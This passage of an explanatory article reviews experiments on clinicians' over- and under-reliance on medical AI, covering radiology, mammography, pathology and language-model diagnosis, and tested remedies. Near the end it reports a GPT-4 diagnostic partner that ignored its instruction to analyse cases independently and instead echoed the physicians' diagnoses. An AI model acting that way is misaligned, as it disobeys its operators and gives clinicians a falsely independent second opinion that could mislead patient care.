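In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether to show them the AI's probabilities and whether to show them the clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it) and abnormalities of the heart and the tissue around it.

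The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It analyses only the image. Before they began, the radiologists learned how well it had performed in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients.

To measure how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion, the researchers needed the same radiologist to assess the same X-ray with and without it. One group of 33 radiologists read X-rays of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. Another 35 read X-rays of 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 assessed each patient only once.

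Most of these findings have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only on imaging, in chest surgery or at autopsy. So the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Because the panel assessed everyone, this standard avoids the partial verification that affects biopsy studies. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the panel. If the AI had detected something real that the panel overlooked, the study would have counted it as an error. The panel also had the history, which the AI lacked, so the AI was at a slight disadvantage. The results were similar when the researchers lowered the cut-off to 30%, kept only the clear-cut cases, or used the other participants' opinions as the standard.

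The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its output with a radiologist's own opinion would have given an AUC of 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own were 18.3% closer to them, but their average error did not fall. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so they could make good use of a more familiar kind of extra information.

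The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had confidently ruled out a finding less accurate.

### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the evidence with one equation:

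log(odds with the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, with a weight b on the AI's evidence and a weight d on the radiologist's own. A perfect reasoner gives both a weight of 1 and uses the AI's likelihood ratio among patients who look the same to her. The researchers define automation neglect as b smaller than d, and automation bias as b larger than d. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which is automation neglect.

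If the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 10, the radiologist should multiply her odds by 10. If she gives it a weight of 0.26, she multiplies them by 10 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.8. A urologist could underweight a prostate score in the same way. The 64-year-old's PI-RADS grade of 3 gives him a starting risk of 11%. A score with a likelihood ratio of 10 among men with that grade should raise his risk to 55%, but a urologist using the same weight would raise it to about 18%. If the threshold for biopsy were 20%, the patient would miss a biopsy he should have. The radiologist's weight of 0.88 on her own reading has much less effect. It moves her estimate slightly towards 50%, from 5% to 7%, for example.

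The estimated weights depend on how much the AI's evidence is assumed to overlap with the radiologist's own. The researchers fitted three versions of the equation. The version that fit best by far assumed that radiologists used the AI's stand-alone ratio, as if its evidence were independent of theirs, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight in all three versions, with estimates from 0.25 to 0.53, so a ratio of 10 would multiply the odds by only 1.8 to 3.4. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The weights also varied between radiologists, and 48% of radiologists improved with the AI.

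Another experiment suggests that no single weight will describe everyone. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 members of the public to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. After giving a probability, each participant saw an AI's recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise the answer. Participants hardly changed their answers when the recommendation confirmed a strong opinion and changed them most when it contradicted one. Two other formulas predicted their answers better than the kind of equation Agarwal and colleagues used. The result may not apply to radiologists, because the participants were lay people and the AI didn't give them a probability, but it is a reason not to treat 0.26 as a constant.

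Giving the AI score too little weight and ignoring its overlap with the radiologist's own reading are errors that can partly cancel out. In the earlier invented MRI example, the correct ratio for a score depended on what the radiologist had seen on the scan. The table compares the correct ratios with those a radiologist would apply if she gave the stand-alone ratio a weight of 0.26.

| MRI and score | Correct ratio | Stand-alone ratio | Stand-alone ratio at a weight of 0.26 |
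|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, high | 1.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Suspicious, low | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Clear, high | 7 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Clear, low | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

In this example, the clinician's two mistakes bring her close to the right answer when the score agrees with the scan. But she changes her mind far too little when the score contradicts the scan, so neglect is most harmful in the cases where the software could have corrected her.

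### Why ignoring overlap can make help harmful

Underweighting a score wastes information, but on its own it can't make decisions worse on average than they would be without the score. Suppose a radiologist estimates a patient's risk at 8% and acts at 10%, and the correct estimate after seeing the score is 30%. If she underweights the score, her new estimate will fall between 8% and 30%. At 9% she still doesn't act, and at 12% she correctly does. Because her estimate moves towards the correct one without passing it, any change in her decision is to the right one. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a radiologist who gives her own evidence full weight. A radiologist who overweights the score can overshoot the correct estimate and end up on the wrong side of her threshold.

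Ignoring overlap is worse because it can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and the software gives this patient a probability of 40%. On its own, that output is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of 6. But the radiologist has already seen an obvious white patch and put the probability at 80%. When a patch is this obvious, the software usually gives a much higher number if the finding is real. Suppose that, among patients with such a patch, outputs near 40% occur in 10% of those who have the finding and 25% of those who don't. The correct likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and her estimate should fall from 80% to about 62%. If she treats the 40% as independent evidence, even at a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to about 86%.

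The radiologists in the experiment showed signs of this error. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The average error fell by 9.5 percentage points in the 25% of readings where the theory predicted that the AI would help, rose by 4.2 points in the 23% where it predicted harm, and rose by 3.2 points in the 52% where it made no firm prediction. Weighted by their shares, these changes nearly cancel out, which explains how an AI that outperforms most radiologists can fail to improve their average performance.

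Clinicians may not notice that a score overlaps with evidence they already have, because agreement feels like confirmation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not the grade, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, not because they saw something new on the image.

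### Which cases to give to the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out when the AI should read an X-ray alone, when a radiologist should read it alone, and when a radiologist should read it with the AI's output. They compared these options at each level of that output, counting the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 per patient for the radiologist's time.

Whether the AI, the radiologist or both should decide a case depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take over the cases in which the AI is uncertain, up to 51% of the total, and in most of those they should not see the AI's output. When the AI gave a patient a very low probability, its output clearly helped the radiologists, but the AI alone was still more accurate than a radiologist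 using it. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they would work with the AI on far more cases, and at a cost of $10,000 per miss the AI alone would decide only 21%.

This is a striking argument against the usual arrangement, in which the radiologist sees every output and makes every decision, but it is less useful as a plan for a particular hospital. The researchers considered one finding at a time, while a real chest X-ray may show several. They did not test whether training or long experience with the tool would correct the radiologists' errors. The AI is also seven years old, and a hospital might reasonably let a more accurate one decide a larger share of cases alone.

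Clinicians also neglect AI advice outside imaging. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them with a large language model. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physician-AI teams over medical AI alone. The low recall rate for women flagged only by the AI in ScreenTrustCAD may also reflect neglect, although a consistent recall standard could explain it too.

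### Following wrong suggestions

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes the best-known evidence for automation bias, an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI, then asked them to assign their own. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists rated correctly.

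| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without one. A simple model gives a rough estimate. It assumes that readers either copy a suggestion or ignore it, and that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. The gap between the two columns is then the share of suggestions that readers copied, about 60% for the inexperienced and 37% for the very experienced. Without suggestions, the inexperienced would have been right about 49% of the time and the very experienced about 72%. By this estimate, even an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would have raised the inexperienced group's overall accuracy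 to 62% and left the very experienced group's almost unchanged at 71%. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists copy wrong suggestions, but weaker evidence that they would be better off without suggestions.

Even small errors in an AI's advice can sway clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study in which researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Six breast radiologists followed the altered advice in around a third of cases.

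*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a percentage risk score. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey each read 15 invented breast cases that included the words "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a percentage. About half of the percentages were wrong, typically by 41 percentage points. Among residents early in their training, 77.3% of management decisions were correct when the estimate was accurate, but only 45.3% were correct when it was wrong. For malignant cases, the share fell from 92% to 48%. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with accurate ones (90.7%).

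The advanced residents also recognised the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI's figure fell from 5 to 1 out of 5, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3. Such errors were probably easier to spot in the experiment than they would be in a clinic, because the residents read written descriptions of the images and the wrong percentages were far off. A score 10 points too high on a blurred scan would be harder to catch.

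### When the software misses the cancer

A wrong mark on a mammogram at least gives the reader something to check. When the software overlooks a cancer, it leaves that part of the image unmarked, just as it would if the tissue were healthy.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. For the 14 normal mammograms that the software wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

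Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, the readers paused to look at something 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers interpreted this to mean the readers searched less when the software had not marked the right area. But the rate of pauses fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Less searching seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it was unmarked.

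The AI reading always came second, so the study can't fully exclude the possibility that the readers had simply become less willing to recall anyone by then. That would also produce both main results. The eye-tracking data count against this explanation, because the readers' gaze changed only on mammograms where the software was wrong.

The better specificity is also doubtful evidence that readers resisted bad advice. The software scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman when reading without AI, but only two when reading with it. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case they followed the software both when this helped and when it did harm.

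The study was small, with only ten readers, and the cases were far from typical. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with under 1% in ordinary screening, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. The readers also had little experience of using AI. The results show what can happen when the software misses a cancer, but not how often it would happen in a screening clinic.

RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study with a more ordinary set of cases, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI and spent more time looking at the real lesions. Their sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The software can therefore draw a reader's eyes towards a cancer as well as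 away from one, and its average effect depends on how often it marks the right place.

### Would any wrong advice do the same?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in AI output mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six answers. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group used ChatGPT.

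The physicians who received flawed answers scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). They also got the leading diagnosis right in a smaller share of cases, by 18 points. Only half of the answers they received contained errors, so if the whole loss came from those cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

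The physicians might have done just as badly if a textbook or a senior colleague had given them the same wrong diagnosis. If so, the term "automation bias" would be misleading. The trial didn't test this, because all the advice came from the same source.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 emergency or internal medicine physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written advice. For each participant, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

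Wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 40 points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians, and the labelled source of the advice made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. A survey of how much staff trust a product may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly.

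On this evidence, the main cause is the wrong advice itself, not the belief that it came from an AI. The label can still matter. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study, used the same materials but only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. One possible reason for the different result is that people discount an AI's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

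Giving too much weight to an AI score can put more patients at risk than giving too much weight to a colleague's opinion. Doctors usually ask for a second opinion on only some cases, after looking at the case themselves, while software can attach an opinion to every scan before anyone has looked. A colleague's mistake affects the doctors who consulted that colleague, but if two radiologists double-read a mammogram with the same software, one software mistake can mislead both.

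The objection does expose a gap in several of these experiments. Qazi, Dratsch and Gaube all compared wrong advice with right advice, so the differences they found combine the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. To measure the harm alone, a study needs a group or round with no advice.

### Why the findings point in both directions

Studies can find both automation neglect and automation bias because they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far people shifted their judgements for a given strength of evidence, while the experiments with wrong advice counted wrong answers. A radiologist can underweight a score and still make a mistake because of it. If her own estimate is 8% and a misleading score has a likelihood ratio of 10, giving the score a weight of 0.26 raises her estimate to about 14%, above a biopsy threshold of 10%. Even a clinician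 who weighs every score perfectly will sometimes make a mistake because a score is wrong, so an error after wrong advice doesn't prove that the clinician gave the advice too much weight.

A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI output hasn't necessarily been misled by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In the other 12, a right diagnosis became a wrong one. Those 12 are only 0.2% of all readings but at least 30% of those in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it, so the effect can look small or large depending on which figure is quoted.

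In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Time pressure did not make wrong changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The share of wrong outputs explains much of the contrast between studies.

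| Study | What the reader saw | Wrong outputs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | AI diagnosis | 2% | No AI |
| Gaube and colleagues | Written advice | 25% | Right advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS category | 30% | Right advice |
| Taib and colleagues | Scored marks on the image | 47% | No AI |
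| Qazi and colleagues | Written answer | 50% | Right advice |

The AI was seldom wrong in the lung pathology trial. Its use corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and was followed by a loss of accuracy in only 32 readings. The other experiments deliberately included many AI errors, because researchers would otherwise need thousands of cases to see how people respond to them.

The same effect can be harmless or serious, depending on what share of cancers the software misses. Suppose readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on cancers the software misses, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues. If the software misses 15% of cancers, overall sensitivity falls by about 5 points, and readers can make up for this if their sensitivity on the cancers it marks rises by about 6 points. If it misses 35%, as it did in that study's test set, the rise would have to be about 17 points. To tell whether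 the software helps, a hospital therefore needs to know how often it misses cancers as well as how staff react to its mistakes.

How clinicians misjudge a score also depends on what the software displays. A radiologist can copy a suggested BI-RADS category because it directly answers her question. She has to combine a probability, such as CheXpert's, with her own evidence, and she may adjust her estimate too little or in the wrong direction. When the software leaves an image unmarked, she has nothing to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

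Finally, people differ in how well they judge their own readings. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that *Radiology* published two apparently contradictory studies a week apart this July. One was the study by Taib and colleagues. In the other, AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane thinks the human reader explains the difference. The mix of cases probably explains at least as much, since the 39% applies only to cancers that the software missed, but some evidence supports Pesapane's view too.

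*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, using 15 findings instead of two. It measured how often each radiologist agreed with the expert panel without AI, and how confident they were in their answers. If a radiologist was 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 points. Radiologists with a smaller gap judge their own accuracy better.

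With the AI, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 percentage points more. Among those with similar gaps, radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 points more. This makes sense because someone who makes more mistakes has more to gain from advice, but only if she doesn't dismiss it out of misplaced confidence. Such misplaced confidence may also be why experience only partly protected readers in Dratsch's study, since a long career doesn't guarantee a realistic view of one's own accuracy.

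These are associations, so they don't prove that making radiologists' confidence more realistic would help them use AI. They are also fragile, since the link with the confidence gap could be due to chance when Martin used a more detailed measure of the gap, or looked only at readings for which the radiologist had the clinical history. The second check is the closest to ordinary practice, because doctors normally have the history. Martin's measure is also an average over many scans, so a radiologist can have a gap of zero and still be overconfident about one patient and underconfident about the next.

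## What reduces over-reliance

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that flawed answers still misled physicians who had been trained in AI. Besides training, researchers have therefore tested changes to what the software displays and how clinicians work with it.

A good remedy makes clinicians less likely to follow incorrect AI scores without making them ignore correct ones. Hiding every score would end automation bias but also lose the benefit of the correct ones. A convincing test of a remedy therefore needs cases where the AI is right, cases where it is wrong, and a comparison without AI. Few of the studies below have all three.

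### Explanations

If clinicians can see why the software gave an answer, they should be able to reject it when the reason is bad. For images, the explanation is usually a map highlighting the areas that most influenced the output.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the effect of AI explanations on hospital clinicians in 13 US states in 2022 and 2023. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For some cases, the researchers deliberately used a biased model.

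AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI, 75.9% with the normal model and 77.4% when that model also gave explanations. The biased model reduced accuracy to 61.7%, about 11 points lower than without AI. When the biased model gave explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, about 9 points lower than without AI, but the difference between the two biased-model results could be due to chance.

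According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for. A highlighted area shows only where the software found its evidence, so the radiologist still has to judge whether there is a tumour there.

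### Comparison cases

Another approach is to give clinicians something to check the AI's answer against. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that shows the AI's diagnosis alongside four X-rays that other physicians had given the same diagnosis. The clinician decides whether they match the patient's X-ray.

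Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays and chose from 14 possible findings. Each physician read three X-rays with each of the four displays in the table. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
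| AI diagnosis and highlighted areas | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and comparison X-rays | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report that the comparison display had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only the X-rays on which the AI was right. Accuracy across all the X-rays, estimated from the table, was about 55% with comparison X-rays, 52% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 38% without AI. Adding comparison X-rays to the diagnosis therefore raised accuracy by about 3 points, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of this size.

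The comparison X-rays did not visibly protect physicians when the AI was wrong. However, the images it misread were so hard that physicians got only 24% right without AI, so a wrong suggestion could not lower their accuracy much. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI erred, but the difficulty could explain the result just as well.

A weakness of the design is that every comparison image shows the diagnosis the AI proposed, so a physician given a wrong suggestion sees four good examples of the wrong disease and none of the right one. The software might work better if it retrieved the past cases that look most like the patient's, whatever their diagnosis. For the 64-year-old, it could show ten similar prostate lesions with their biopsy results, including the benign ones. This version would need its own trial, and any biopsy errors would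 carry over into the examples.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

Software can also withhold its output when that output is likely to mislead, which computer scientists call selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it in simulations, which assume that clinicians who receive no output decide as they would if the software didn't exist.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases again came from real patients with acute respiratory failure. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, with 50 as the cut-off. Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it, and three of those six included at least one misleading score. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score.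 The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones.

The table covers only conditions with misleading scores. Missed treatment is the share of patients' actual conditions that clinicians left untreated, and unnecessary treatment is the share of absent conditions that they treated.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
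| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Unlike several of the earlier experiments, this one also tested the same conditions without AI, so the fall from 62% to 50% is a better estimate of the harm that wrong scores do. But the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall.

Withholding the scores recovered 5 of the 12 points. It removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 11 more untreated than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. (The rates come from separate statistical models, which is why error rates of 41% and 42% can accompany an accuracy of 55%.)

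Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent. They first had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this evidently didn't prevent the effect. The scores that remained visible may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatment was 13 points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not statistically test the difference between the two increases.

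Withholding scores would help less in a hospital than in the study, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and, to imitate an imperfect filter, a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores. A hospital can only hide scores that look doubtful, such as those near the cut-off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are on the wrong side of the cut-off, and the hospital hides the 200 closest to it, 60 of which are wrong. Then 70% of the hidden scores are right, and clinicians still see 40 wrong ones, which look the most convincing because they are far from the cut-off.

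Hiding scores in the middle of the range may still help, because those scores made radiologists less accurate in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But staff who know the rule can infer from a blank that the score was in the middle, and they may start treating the blank as a score.

In a prostate program, the danger would be that a urologist takes a missing score as reassurance. The display should give the reason, for example "No score: metal hip implant", and add that a missing score does not mean low risk. Hospitals also need to count missed cancers separately for patients without a score, because accuracy averaged over all patients could hide an increase in that group.

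### Confidence cues

Software can display a doubtful output with a warning instead of hiding it, which should direct the clinician's scrutiny to the cases that need it most. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations, and both groups received these, unlike in the team's earlier trial.

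One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, an average rating of 70% would be red and one of 95% orange.

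Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence that changing the display can help physicians who receive flawed advice, although the interval includes gains too small to matter much. The cues were shown together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect.

The signal may also have been unusually good at finding these errors. GPT-5.1 generated the recommendations and was one of the three models that rated them, but the researchers had altered the flawed ones, so it wasn't rating its own mistakes. A model rating its own mistake might well repeat the same reasoning and give a high rating. Models from other companies would help only if they didn't share the error, as with running two AI programs on one scan.

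It is also unclear how to adapt the cue to an AI risk score. If the software shows "40% risk, 70% confidence", a urologist could easily multiply the two percentages or read the wrong one. A warning about a specific problem, such as a blurred scan or a type of patient missing from the validation data, seems safer. The software could also put the score in local terms, such as "of 50 men here with similar scores, 12 had significant cancer". Both suggestions follow from the earlier checks on validity, but no trial like this one supports either.

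### Who judges first

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If a radiologist sees an 80% score before she looks at the scan, she may interpret everything on the scan to fit that score. Recording her own opinion before she sees the score should give her something to compare it with.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a common measure of how far advice moves someone's judgement:

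weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a urologist estimates a risk of 20%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 30%, she has given the score a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the score, and 1 means that she adopted it. This measure uses plain percentages, so it is not comparable with the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for evidence expressed as odds. A weight of 0.5 is roughly right if the score is independent of her own estimate and equally accurate, so a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. In one study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI, the average weight was about 0.54.

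In the experiment, the pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on their own two weeks before they saw the AI's figure. The AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's earlier estimate did, and its influence grew when the experts were short of time. This shows that a numeric output can shift experts' estimates towards it. The experiment is weak evidence on whether judging first reduces over-reliance, because the two-week gap was meant to separate the two readings, whereas in a clinic the doctor would record an opinion a minute before seeing the score.

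*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders for consulting an AI. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers first and could revise them after seeing the analysis. In both groups, the system could then compare the two opinions and comment on the differences.

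Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's output, when they had only ordinary resources such as reference websites, so using the AI in either order was better than using those resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored about 9 points higher (confidence interval 1 to 16) and were slightly faster.

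Anchoring could still be harmful despite this result. The AI scored 87% by itself, compared with the physicians' 75%, so being pulled towards its answers usually helped. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial could not show how well either order protects against them. When physicians went first, the AI's comments improved their scores on the final decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12 (8%). The AI-first group has no equivalent count because those physicians never recorded an opinion of their own.

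Everett and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) as evidence that radiologists anchor on AI findings they see at the start. Outside medicine, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers were less easily misled when they had to form their own plan first. It also describes the opposite risk, that people become committed to their first answer and reject good advice.

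Physicians who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may stick with their first answer even when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after AI advice only 35% to 47% of the time. Physicians who had the AI's help while making their diagnosis did about as well as those who got it afterwards, and sometimes better.

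Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the software's output are probably somewhat less likely to adopt wrong advice, but also somewhat less likely to adopt right advice. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how often the software is right when it disagrees with the clinician. Suppose judging first makes a clinician 10 percentage points less likely to adopt a wrong output and 5 points less likely to adopt a right one. It then improves decisions if the software is right in fewer than two-thirds of disagreements, and worsens them if the software is right more often than that.

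The order also affects doctors and patients. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that showing AI advice after doctors have formed an opinion makes contradictions more obvious and can feel like a challenge to senior doctors' authority. Patients seem to prefer this order, however. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the output, though the order made less difference to whether they would follow the doctor's advice.

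Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses. They had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. An MRI program that receives only the images cannot copy the radiologist in this way, but a language model that reads her draft report can. A second opinion adds very little if it repeats the first, so the clinic should keep her first reading out of any system that is meant to give an independent view.

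### Assigning responsibility

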